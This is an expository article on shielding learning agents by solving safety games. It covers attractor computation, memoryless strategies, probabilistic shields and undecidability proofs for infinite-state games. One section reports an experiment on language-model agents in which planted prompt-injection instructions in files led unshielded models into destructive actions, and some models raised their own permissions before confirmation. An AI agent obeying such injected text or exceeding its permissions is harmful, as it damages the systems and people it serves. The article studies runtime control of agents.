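# Shields for learned agents with unbounded state, and safety games whose solution may never finish

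## How a shield is computed by solving a safety game

A shield sits between a learning agent and its environment. It allows only actions after which the system can still be kept safe whatever the environment does next, and it blocks or replaces all others. Before the agent starts work, engineers usually compute the shield by solving a safety game, in which one player must keep the system out of bad states forever and the other tries to force it into one. The computation always ends if the game has finitely many states. But real systems often contain counters, queues or stored data with no fixed upper limit, and if this makes the number of states infinite, the computation may never finish. Which guarantees survive, and whether a shield can cover an agent with unlimited memory, depends largely on which part of the system contains the unlimited quantity.

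In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit automatically from a logical description of how its outputs should respond to its inputs. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game between a system player and an environment player, as Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*. The plays last for ever, but the game graph is finite. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and others proposed attaching a small synthesised component, the shield, to a running system to enforce safety rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the shield to learning agents, and most later work on shielded learning starts from that construction.

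### Reinforcement learning and safety specifications

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many steps the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run.

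Trial and error is a poor way to learn when errors do real damage. A designer can penalize bad outcomes, but the agent may have to run into them before it learns to avoid them, and even a trained policy is not guaranteed to avoid them. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart after every crash. The car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of the run.

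To build a shield, a designer first has to define "safe" in a safety specification. This is a rule whose every violation occurs within finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. Examples are "the water level never falls below one litre" and "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the demand that a drone should eventually reach its destination, which is not a safety specification because no finite flight proves that the drone will never arrive.

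A finite automaton can track a specification of this kind if a finite record is enough to check it. The automaton has a finite set of states Q, with a subset F of safe states. At each step it reads an observation and an action, then moves to its next state. A behaviour satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never leaves F. For the valve rule, the automaton's state must record whether the valve is open or closed and how recently it last moved.

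### Building the game

Determining which actions are dangerous requires a model of the environment as well as the specification. For example, a car heading for a cliff is still on the road, and whether braking will help depends on how cars move. The designer therefore supplies a second automaton, an abstraction of the environment. This is a smaller model, usually finite, that allows everything the real environment can do and possibly more. Instead of the environment's full state, it reads a label l, from a set L, that keeps only the details relevant to safety.

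Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two automata into a safety game. A game state g pairs a state from the specification automaton with one from the abstraction, so the set of game states is G = Q × Q′, where Q′ is the state set of the abstraction. In each round, the environment player first chooses a label l. The system player, which stands for the agent together with its shield, then chooses an action a from the action set A. Both automata read the pair (l, a) and advance, which gives the next game state δ(g, l, a).

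A game state is unsafe if the specification automaton has left its safe states while the abstraction automaton is still within its own. If the abstraction automaton has left its safe states, the environment has done something that the model rules out, and the construction counts this as a win for the system player. Without this rule, the environment player could win by making moves that never occur in reality, and the solver might report that no shield exists. The guarantee therefore holds only as long as the real environment stays within the model. Koenighofer and colleagues likewise note that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield gives no protection against reaching it.

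This game has no probabilities. A gust of wind may have a one-in-a-hundred chance in the learning problem, but the environment player can choose it every time in the game. This worst-case assumption makes the guarantee absolute, but it can also make the shield overcautious. A coarse model adds to the caution because it gives the environment player moves that the real environment lacks. In *Shielded Analysis*, a study of safety games for network defence, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) proved that taking moves away from the adversary either enlarges the set of states from which the defender wins or leaves it unchanged.

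### Solving the game

The aim is to find the winning region, the set of game states from which the system player can stay safe for ever against any environment. The usual method works backwards from the unsafe states, and its basic step is the enforceable predecessor. For a set X of game states, this is the set of states from which a given player can force the play into X in one round, with one move by each side. For the environment player in the game above it is

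Pre(X) = { g ∈ G : there is an l ∈ L such that δ(g, l, a) ∈ X for every a ∈ A }.

In words, the environment has some move after which every reply by the system leads into X. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives the operator as a logical formula for either player. The system's version has the opposite quantifiers, so for every environment move l, the system has a reply a that leads into X.

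The predecessor of X depends on who moves first. In the drone example of Koenighofer and colleagues, the drone picks a direction and the wind then pushes it. With this order, a state belongs to the predecessor if, for every action, the environment has a response that leads into X. From one cell of their grid, the wind can push the drone into the same building whether it flies north or east, so that cell is already dangerous. Committing before seeing the other side's move never helps a player, so with the same sets of moves, the dangerous region is at least as large as it would be if the environment moved first.

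Let U be the set of unsafe states. The computation starts with A₀ = U and repeats

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ Pre(Aₙ)

until a round adds nothing. Aₙ contains exactly the states from which the environment can force a violation within n rounds. The final set A is the attractor of U, the set of all states from which the environment can force the play into U at all. It is a fixpoint: one more round of the computation leaves it unchanged. The winning region W is everything else, W = G \ A.

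Lecture slides by Könighofer (2024), in *Reactive Synthesis*, show the procedure on a graph with seven states, of which only q7 is unsafe. The procedure first removes q6, because the system player cannot guarantee that a play reaching it will avoid q7. It then removes q1. The computation stops there, because the system player can keep the play within the remaining states, q2 to q5, forever.

Two short arguments show that W is the right set. A state outside A is not in Pre(A), since otherwise another round would have added it. So for every move of the environment, the system has a reply that stays outside A. The same holds from each new state, so the system can avoid U forever. From a state added in round n, the environment has a move after which every reply leads into Aₙ₋₁. It can then force play into Aₙ₋₂, and so on down to U. Hsain and Almuhammadi call the states added in a given round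 a shell, and use the depth of the shells to measure how far a system is from disaster under best play.

When G is finite, the computation must end. The sets Aₙ never shrink, and the computation stops when a round adds no new state, so a game with N states has at most N rounds that add states. *Synthesis* tools often run an equivalent iteration that starts with all states and removes those the system player cannot defend. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives the number of states as the bound for that version too. With sensible bookkeeping, the total work grows in proportion to the number of states and moves in the game graph.

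Solving a finite game also shows whether a shield exists. If the initial state lies in A, the environment has a strategy that beats every defence, so no shield exists for this specification and this model. The designer then has to relax the specification, improve the model or change the system.

### Reading the shield off the winning region

Once W is known, the shield needs very little further computation. It keeps track of the current game state g by running the two automata alongside the real system. When it observes the label l, it permits the actions

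{ a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

This set is never empty while the play is in W, because every state in W has a safe reply to every label. The shield permits only these actions, which keeps the play in W, so the same argument applies at the next step.

A designer can place the shield before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of permitted actions to choose from. This suits learning algorithms that accept a mask of forbidden actions, as versions of several common ones do. A shield placed after the agent checks the chosen action a. If δ(g, l, a) lies in W, the action passes unchanged; if not, the shield substitutes an action that does lead into W. This arrangement works even for an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly,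 Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case with two robots side by side, where one chooses to stay and the other chooses to move into the first robot's cell. The shield makes both stay, which changes only the second robot's action.

When a shield corrects an action, the question for learning is which action should get credit for what happens next. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent update its estimate for the action that the environment executed. For the rejected action, they offer a choice between a punishment and the same reward. Neither option ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

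This shield also interferes as little as possible. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes this property using a maximally permissive winning strategy, which allows every behaviour that any winning strategy allows. Such a strategy disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. In the corresponding proof, Alshiekh and colleagues take an action that the shield has blocked and construct another environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which that action would leave a real chance of a violation no matter how the agent behaved afterwards. A shield computed from the model alone cannot rule out that environment, so it has to block the action.

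In practice, all the heavy computation happens in advance. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a library that analyses the model once, before training, and then uses the stored results to filter actions while the agent runs. Their shields can also allow a small, chosen probability of harm. They report that reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields so far, and attribute this to a lack of convenient tools and the effort of writing the model. The size of the environment is also a limit, but current methods can handle billions of states.

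### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent controls the inflow valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. It does not control the outflow, which is between 0 and 1 litre per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way. The agent's task is to learn to save energy. The safety specification requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, and that the valve, once opened or closed, stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear.

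The product of the two automata is a game with 602 states, once all states that violate the specification are merged into one error state and all states that contradict the model are merged into one state that the system always wins. Most of the 602 states are winning. When the water level gets too low, the resulting shield lets water in until the level reaches 4 litres. It also prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

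Both numbers follow from the three-second rule. Levels are in whole litres, and each round of the game lasts one second. Suppose the level is 98 and the valve is open and must stay open for one more second. The environment can choose full inflow and no outflow. If the system leaves the valve open, the level reaches 100, which violates the specification. If it closes the valve, it breaks the three-second rule. Since both replies are bad, this state joins the attractor in the first round of the computation. A state with 96 litres and two seconds to go joins in the second round, because the environment can turn it into the state with 98 litres and one second to go.

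A state with the valve closed at 94 litres is not losing, since the system can leave the valve closed. The shield forbids opening it there, because that can lead to the losing state of 96 litres with two seconds left before the valve may close. Opening it at 93 litres is allowed because the level rises at worst to 95, 97 and then 99 litres, which is just within the limit. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the tank. Closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank dry, but closing it at 4 litres is safe because the level can fall only to 3, 2 and then 1 before the valve may open again.

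The shield therefore stops the valve from opening at 94 litres, when the tank still has room for six more. A monitor that waited for a bad reading would act too late, because the valve would already have to stay open. Stopping the valve may sometimes be unnecessary, since someone might have drawn hot water and kept the level down, but the model does not guarantee this. In the experiment, the shield took less than a second to compute, and agents trained with it found the best policy considerably sooner than agents trained without it.

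### Four places where something unbounded can enter

Everything in the tank game is finite: the levels, the seconds the specification has to count, and the two actions. The four places where an unbounded quantity can enter such a setting are the agent's memory, the environment's state, the record the specification must keep, and the data carried by actions. Each affects the computation differently.

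The game does not represent the agent's own memory, which may be a log that grows with every step or a set of notes that the agent extends as it works. A game state consists of a specification state and an abstraction state, and the solver considers every possible action at every state, regardless of how the agent would choose that action. The argument that one shield covers every agent starts from this fact.

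The environment's state is unbounded if, for example, jobs can pile up in a queue with no maximum length. Heim and Dimitrova (2023) study such games in *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration*. Their simplest example has two control locations and an integer variable x. A game state includes the value of x, so there are infinitely many states. The bound of N rounds no longer applies, and the computation may keep adding states forever.

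The record needed to check a specification can grow without limit even when the environment is finite. Cano and colleagues examine rules about speed, acceleration and jerk for a vehicle that moves between finitely many positions. A rule of order k, where speed has order 1 and acceleration order 2, concerns k + 1 consecutive positions. They proved that a shield needs to store exactly k past positions, which it checks together with the proposed next one. This record is finite for any fixed k, but some safety specifications have no such k. For example, a payment system must never pay out more than it has taken in. Any violation shows up immediately, but checking the rule requires a running balance that has no upper limit. This record is part of the game state, so the game again becomes infinite.

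An action can carry data, such as the amount of a money transfer or a text of any length. The solver then can't try out the actions one by one and has to reason about all of them at once with logical formulas. The game can still have finitely many states. If the only rule is that no single transfer may exceed 1,000 euros, two game states are enough, "no violation so far" and "violation", and the computation ends after at most two rounds, provided that the solver can decide each round. If the rule instead limits the total of all transfers to what customers have paid in, the specification's record has to include the amounts, and the set of game states becomes infinite.

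## The case that a shield covers any agent, whatever it remembers

Most researchers who build shields think an absolute guarantee is possible even if an agent's memory grows without limit and learning keeps changing the rule it follows, because the agent's memory is not part of the safety game. The solver does the same work for an agent that logs everything it has seen as for an agent with one bit of memory, so the log cannot make the computation run for ever.

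Shields had this independence before anyone applied them to learning. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them for hardware designs that were too complex to verify. Such a shield deals with a small set of critical properties and ignores the rest of the design, so it can succeed where a full analysis fails. Alshiekh and colleagues make only mild assumptions about the learning algorithm's inputs and outputs, and none about how it works inside. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues note that shields need no access to the agent's internals and that one shield can serve many variants of the same agent. They prove that their own construction, which also handles numerical inputs and outputs, is correct for any external controller.

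*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's current choice, and returns the choice to execute. The agent's policy is not an input, so the definition makes the shield independent of how the agent makes its choices. The water tank game, for example, is the same whether the agent is a small table of numbers or a neural network that rereads ten years of measurements before each decision.

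### The proof by induction

Let the agent be any rule, possibly randomized, that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed, done and written down. Let gₜ be the game state after t rounds. The claim is that if the play starts in the winning region W, then gₜ is in W for every t.

The start is in W by assumption. If gₜ is in W, then for any label the environment chooses, at least one action leads back into W, and the shield lets only such actions through. So gₜ₊₁ is in W, whatever the agent proposed. Since W contains no unsafe state, the play never visits one.

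This proof doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its proposal. Suppose the tank holds 94 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the agent has recorded someone drawing hot water at this hour every day for ten years. The agent has a good reason to open the valve, but the shield still blocks it because the game state is the same as it would have been on the first day. The agent loses a little efficiency if the records are a good guide, but the tank won't overflow even if they're wrong.

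The proof also covers an agent that uses its memory to plan, for instance by combining many steps that are each harmless alone. The current game state includes any danger the earlier steps have built up. The plan can succeed only if some step takes the play out of W, and the shield blocks that step.

Only two properties of W matter here. W contains no unsafe state, and from each state in W the system player can answer every label with an action that leads back into W. Koenighofer and colleagues call a set with the second property inductive. A smaller set with both properties would protect the system just as well, but the shield would then block some safe actions.

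### Why extra memory does not help in a safety game

A strategy may use the entire history of a play. A memoryless strategy, also called positional, uses only the current game state. In many kinds of game, strategies that use the history can do things that memoryless ones cannot. For example, a drone that must eventually reach its destination may circle any finite number of times on the way. A strategy that allows up to five circles has to count them. Whatever limit a strategy sets, another strategy can allow one more circle, so no strategy allows all acceptable behaviour.

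Safety games lack this complication. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz proved that the maximally permissive winning strategy of a safety game is memoryless, since it only has to keep the play in W. A strategy that remembers the whole past cannot allow any more plays and still win, because letting the play leave W means it is no longer winning. They also proved a converse, that any game with such a most permissive strategy is a safety game apart from its labelling.

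If the system player can win, it can win without memory, even in an infinite game. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022) state this result in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* and describe it as folklore. Suppose the system player can win from some state with a strategy that may need an enormous memory. After that strategy answers a label, the rest of it still wins from the new state, so the new state is also in W. A table that lists one such answer for every state in W and every label is therefore a strategy that needs no memory and never leaves W. In an infinite game, the table has infinitely many rows, and the argument gives no method for computing them.

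An agent also cannot win from a state outside W by remembering more, because the system player has no winning strategy of any kind from there. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) makes the same point in terms of memoryless strategies, which win exactly when they keep the play inside W.

The only memory necessary is the record that the specification requires. In an example by Colcombet and colleagues, the letters a and b must never both occur in a play. The environment picks one of them first and the system player picks second, so the system player has to remember the environment's choice. The states of the safety game already include this record, so a strategy for that game needs no additional memory.

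Colcombet and colleagues also worked out how much of this record a winning strategy needs. After any past, some set of futures is still acceptable. If the game offers finitely many moves at each point, the number of memory states needed in the worst case is the size of the largest collection of these sets in which none contains another.

Their theorem applies to the payment system that must never pay out more than it has taken in. If every transfer is one euro, a higher balance makes more futures acceptable, so of any two sets of acceptable futures, one contains the other. The largest collection in which no set contains another therefore has size one, and a winning strategy does not need to track the balance, even though the balance has no upper limit. Each location in the system has a smallest balance from which the system player can stay solvent forever, and the player can act as if it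 had only that much. A shield designed to interfere as little as possible still needs the real balance, because a higher balance makes more payments safe.

### When the guarantee concerns a probability

Absolute safety is often unattainable, and many recent shields guarantee only that the probability of harm stays below a threshold. Heck and colleagues compared this with a threshold of zero, where the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged, including policies that depend on the whole history. They proved that, for any threshold strictly between zero and one, no shield can do both in every environment.

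The counterexample has five states. The play moves from the start to one of two states with equal probability, and in each the agent can choose a harmless action or one that ends in disaster. The permitted risk is one half. An agent that takes the bad action in only one of the two states is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both is certain to fail. If the play reaches the first state and the agent proposes the bad action, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the other state, which this play will never visit.

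Here the agent's policy affects how permissive the shield can be, but not whether it can be safe. A shield can still be safe for every agent if it is designed for the worst case on the paths it does not observe, but it will then sometimes restrict an agent that was already safe.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid much of this drawback by requiring more information from the agent. With each action, the agent also divides its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. In the five-state example, it could assign the whole allowance to the first state and none to the second. The shield would then permit the bad action in the first state and block it in the second, for a total risk of exactly one half. Policies in their framework are functions of the entire history, and every policy that complies with the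 shield meets the required probability. This holds even if the real system has infinitely many states, as long as the shield's abstraction is finite.

### A language model with an unbounded transcript

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies the argument to software agents built on language models. Such an agent receives a goal in plain language, calls a tool, for example to read or delete a file, sees the result and continues until it has finished. Its state is the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies, which can grow without limit. The paper treats the model as an opaque controller that operators may replace every few months.

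The shield uses the transcript only through a short list of true-or-false facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is in a protected directory and whether an irreversible call has taken place. A function φ maps each transcript h to the truth values of these facts. With k facts there are at most 2ᵏ combinations, however long the transcript becomes. The actions are a finite set of tool-call types, and the shield D lists the permitted types for each combination.

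In their definition, a controller is any rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. It may use the full transcript, change over time and make random choices. A controller is admissible if every action it executes is on the shield's list, so an agent that proposes forbidden calls is still admissible if the shield blocks them.

The quantity of interest is the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within T steps. This guarantee covers a limited horizon and allows some risk, whereas the safety game allowed none and ran for ever. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Lemma 1 gives the worst-case risk over all admissible controllers. With no steps left, V₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With k steps left, an unsafe state still has the value 1, a state in which the agent has safely stopped has the value 0,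 and for every other state

Vₖ(s) = max over a ∈ D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The worst controller picks, at every step, the permitted action with the highest chance of eventual harm. Suppose that the riskiest permitted call causes harm one time in a hundred and otherwise changes nothing. The worst controller repeats it, and over ten steps the risk comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

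The recursion does not involve the transcript, but it covers controllers that use all of it. The proof is again by induction. Take any transcript h with φ(h) = s, and let wₖ(h) be the probability that a particular controller causes harm within k more steps. This probability is an average over the controller's possible actions, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. The controller's memory affects only the weights. By the previous step of the induction, each term in the average is at most the maximum in the formula above, so the average is too. Therefore wₖ(h) ≤ Vₖ(s) for every transcript and every controller. The argument assumes that, given the facts and the action, the rest of the transcript carries no further information about the next state.

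P is unknown in practice, so Theorem 1 uses estimates from logs. For each state and action, the engineer lists the possible outcomes, and Baheri and Wei estimate their probabilities from the frequencies in the logs, with a margin of error. The recursion then takes the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities within the margin. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the result is an upper bound on the true risk for every admissible controller at once. An operator can therefore swap one language model for another and keep the same certificate. Baheri and Wei's contribution is to obtain this certificate from ordinary logs. They do not present the coverage of all controllers as new, since shielding provides it by construction.

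Running the worst controller is the most direct test of a claim about all controllers. On a small grid with known probabilities, Baheri and Wei built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes and certified a risk of at most 7.2% over 16 steps. They then had an adversary always play the most dangerous permitted action. It reached the unsafe area in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, close to the exact worst case of 0.9%. Without a shield, the worst controller almost always reaches the unsafe area.

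### Seven controllers behind one shield

The experiment with language models used a simulated file system in which the agent could read, write, delete and send data, and change permissions. The agent's task was to obtain confirmation and then make an authorized change to production files. Calls misfired with probability 0.12. The agent could cause harm by acting on production files with permissions obtained before the confirmation, or by taking a destructive action elsewhere and then sending data out.

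To build the shield, Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either of these things, so the logs contained no example of harm. The shield still blocked the dangerous actions, because the method assumes the worst about actions it has not observed. A simpler shield treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. With this simpler shield in place, an adversary caused harm in all 200 repetitions.

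Baheri and Wei then ran seven controllers behind the first shield without refitting it. One was the scripted agent. The other six were Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The models received the full transcript but not the list of facts. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but a fourth blocked call in a row ended the episode.

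Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, a file that the agent read contained a planted instruction intended to make it do damage, an attack known as prompt injection. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended unsafely. At 95% confidence, the true rate with the shield is at most about 2% for any single controller, and the average rate across all seven is at most 0.29%. The table gives the results for five of the seven controllers.

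| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5B model, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3B model, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B model, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7B model, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Without the shield, the 7B model at temperature 0 did harm only when attacked, and the attack worked in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. With the shield, the attack never worked. The shield blocked 39 calls, all of which came from the planted instruction, and the model completed its task as often as it did without the shield.

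The 3B model succeeded far more often with the shield than without it. Its usual mistake was to raise its own permissions before it had the confirmation. When the shield refused this and made it choose again, it often got the confirmation. The 1.5B model at temperature 0 made the same forbidden opening move in every episode and did not recover. It never caused harm, but it also never completed the task, because the shield only blocks bad actions and leaves the agent to find a good one.

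These models are small and well behind the best of 2026. This matters less than in an ordinary safety test, because the bound does not depend on the controller's capability. However, the planted instruction was aimed at a kind of harm that the engineers' list of facts already covered, so the experiment did not test the shield against an agent that looked for harmful effects outside the list.

### What the argument requires

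The proof places no limit on the agent's memory, but it does rely on the following conditions about the agent's surroundings:

- Every action that can affect safety passes through the shield. The induction covers executed actions only if the shield had the chance to block them.
- The shield sees the current game state. Otherwise it cannot tell which actions lead back into W. For Baheri and Wei, this means that it must know the true values of the listed facts.
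- The real environment stays within the model. For a probabilistic guarantee, the true probabilities must also lie within the margins, and the environment must respond to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

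## The case that unbounded data makes shields impossible to compute in general

The induction behind a shield assumes that the winning region W has already been computed. In a game with infinitely many states, computing W is the hard part. Heim and Dimitrova note that solving such games is undecidable, which means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every game in finite time. When the environment or the specification holds unbounded data, a shield may therefore exist even though engineers have no general way to compute it.

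### A robot that should never leave its base

A small game shows how the computation can run forever. A robot is either at its base or away, and its battery holds x units of charge, where x is any natural number. At base, the robot may stay, which adds one unit, or leave, which uses no charge. Each round away from base uses one unit. In that round, the environment first opens or closes the road home, and if the road is open, the robot may return. Being away with x = 0 is unsafe. Neither side ever has more than two options, so the charge is the only unbounded quantity.

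The solver starts with the unsafe states, "away with x = 0". If the robot is away with one unit, the environment can announce that the road is closed. The robot must then stay out, and its charge drops to zero, so this state joins the attractor in the first round. With two units, the environment can close the road and bring about the state with one unit, so the state with two units joins in the second round. After k rounds the solver has

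Aₖ = "away with x at most k".

No state at base is ever added, because the robot can always stay there. Each round adds exactly one state, and the process never ends.

Symbolic computation, which works with formulas that describe whole sets of states, does not help by itself. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) applies the classical fixpoint algorithms to such formulas. For the robot, "away and x ≤ 1000" is hardly longer than "away and x ≤ 1", but the formula still changes in every round, so the solver never reaches a fixpoint. In an example by Heim and Dimitrova, the set likewise grows from x ≤ 42 to x ≤ 43, then x ≤ 44, and so on. Starting with all states and removing the losing ones doesn't help either, because the solver removes the same states one at a time.

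A person can see at once that a robot that leaves base with any finite charge can be stranded, because the environment can keep the road closed forever. All the "away" states are therefore losing, W consists of all the states at base, and the shield's only rule is never to leave. The attractor has a very short description, "away", but the iteration approaches this set without ever producing it.

### The same robot with a guarantee about the road

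Now suppose the road is never closed for more than two rounds in a row. The game state needs one more number, c, the number of closed rounds since the robot left or since the road was last open, whichever is more recent. Once c reaches 2, the environment has to open the road. The charge x is still unbounded.

The unsafe states are again those with the robot away and x = 0, whatever the value of c. With one unit left, the robot is lost if c is 0 or 1, because the environment can still close the road. If c is 2, the road must be open, and the robot gets home on its last unit. The first round therefore adds two states. With two units left, the environment has to close the road twice, which it can do only if c is 0, so the second round adds one state.

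The third round adds nothing. If the robot has three units and c is 0, the environment can close the road twice, but then has to open it while the robot still has one unit. The computation stops with the attractor

A = "away with x + c at most 2".

The robot always leaves with c = 0, so the shield lets it leave only with at least 3 units. Once the robot is out, the shield makes it take an open road home whenever staying out another round would bring it below 3 units.

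This game also has infinitely many states, but the computation ended after two additions because, with the guarantee about the road, the environment either wins within two rounds or not at all. The original game has no limit on how long the environment may need to force a violation. A robot with more charge survives longer but still loses, so the solver keeps finding losing states that take one more round. If the guarantee allowed N closed rounds in a row, the computation would stop after N additions, with the rule "leave with at least N + 1 units". For N equal to a billion, the plain iteration would still end, but it might take too long to be practical.

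### Encoding a two-counter machine

The robot game defeats one procedure. The proof that every procedure fails on some game uses a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer program. It has a finite list of instructions and two counters, each of which holds a natural number. In the definition by Doyen (2011), in *Monotonic Games*, an instruction has one of two forms:

- add one to a counter and go to another instruction;
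- if a counter is zero, go to one instruction, and otherwise subtract one from it and go to another.

Both counters start at zero, and one instruction halts the machine. The machine is deterministic, so it has exactly one run, as *Improved Undecidability Results for Reachability Games on Recursive Timed Automata* (2014) points out. The halting problem is to decide whether this run ever reaches the halting instruction. No algorithm can do this for every two-counter machine, because two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, though very slowly.

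Any such machine can be rewritten as a safety game:

1. A game state (q, m, n) consists of the current instruction q and the values m and n of the two counters.
2. In each round the environment has one label and the system player has one action. The game state changes as instruction q prescribes.
3. A state is unsafe if q is the halting instruction.
4. The play starts at the first instruction with both counters at zero.

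The system player wins this game exactly if the machine never halts. A procedure that solved every safety game with two counters would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. For example, if the machine checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, a shield exists for the corresponding game exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

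A designer might object that neither side chooses anything in this game, and that real queues and batteries have no instruction that tests for exactly zero. Abdulla, Bouajjani and d'Orso removed the zero test in *Monotonic and Downward Closed Games*. Moves in their games can only raise or lower a counter, and no move can take a counter below zero. The environment runs the machine, and the system player acts as a referee.

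When the machine adds one to a counter, the environment performs the addition and the system player has to let the play continue. When the machine tests a counter, the environment picks a branch. It can take the "not zero" branch only by subtracting one, which is impossible if the counter is at zero, so it cannot take this branch falsely. To take the "zero" branch, it only has to claim that the counter is zero. The system player can accept the claim or challenge it by subtracting one from the same counter. If the claim is true, the subtraction is unavailable and the play goes on. If it is false, the subtraction succeeds and the play enters a loop that is safe forever.

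If the machine halts, the environment follows the true run, no challenge is available, and the play reaches the halting instruction. If the machine never halts, the system player challenges each false claim and accepts all others. The play then ends up in the safe loop if the environment ever makes a false claim, and otherwise follows a run that never halts. The environment therefore wins if and only if the machine halts, so these games are undecidable too.

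The two counters could be the lengths of two job queues in the environment or two running balances in the specification's record. The result is the same either way, because the solver works only with the combined game state. Sağlam and Zetzsche (2026) report in *Infinite-state games with energy objectives beyond counters* that with two such counters, it is undecidable even whether a player can keep the play going for ever, and almost all other games on them are undecidable too.

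### What divergence and undecidability each imply

Divergence means that one procedure never finishes on one game, while undecidability means that no procedure can solve every game in some infinite collection. In the example of the robot that should never leave, the plain iteration diverges, but another algorithm solves the game. The game has a single counter, and *Parity games played on transition graphs of one-counter processes* gives a method for solving such games with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. A solver that keeps running is therefore weak evidence that the game itself is hard.

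Undecidability means that no method is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on every game. A particular game can still be solvable, since the system player either wins from the start or does not, and an engineer may well be able to prove which.

It also rules out a general way to calculate how long a solver must run. Suppose a program could compute, for any two-counter game, a number N such that a losing start state always joins the attractor within N rounds. Running the solver for N rounds would then decide every game, and therefore the halting problem, which is undecidable. So no program can compute such a bound, even a very loose one. If a solver has run for a month without reaching the start state, that state may still be losing, but the rounds completed so far support a guarantee for a limited time.

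In some games, one player can win, but only with a strategy that no program can carry out. Walukiewicz, in *Pushdown processes*, mentions an example by Wolfgang Thomas in which the game is defined by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

### Why losing states are easier to find than winning ones

A solver that never finishes may still give useful partial results, because every state it has added to the attractor is losing. If the system player has finitely many replies to each label, the solver also adds each losing state after some finite number of rounds.

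To see why, let A* be the union of all the sets Aₙ, and take a state g outside it. For any label, at least one reply must lead to a state outside A*. Otherwise each reply would lead into some Aₙ. Since there are finitely many replies, the largest of these sets, say A_N, would contain all the resulting states. Then g would have been added in round N + 1, which contradicts g being outside A*. So the system player always has a reply that keeps the play outside A*, and g is winning. The argument still holds if the environment has infinitely many labels, because the environment needs only one good label to win.

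If the solver can carry out each round, this makes the attractor computation a semi-algorithm for showing that no shield exists. Any answer it gives is correct, and it will eventually report a losing start state, but it may never finish if the start state is not losing. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for a short attack by the environment. In the paper's example, the environment picks an integer x in each round, and the system player answers with an integer y. If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x.

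A search one round deep finds no attack, but a search two rounds deep finds that the environment can pick 1 and then 2. The second y must then be an integer greater than 1 and less than 2, and there is none. The environment can play these two numbers whatever the system player answers. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that any attack of this kind rules out a shield. Failing to find one does not prove that a shield exists, because the environment may need to react to the system player's moves or play for longer. They add further searches for attacks that react, and these searches are complete up to the chosen number of rounds.

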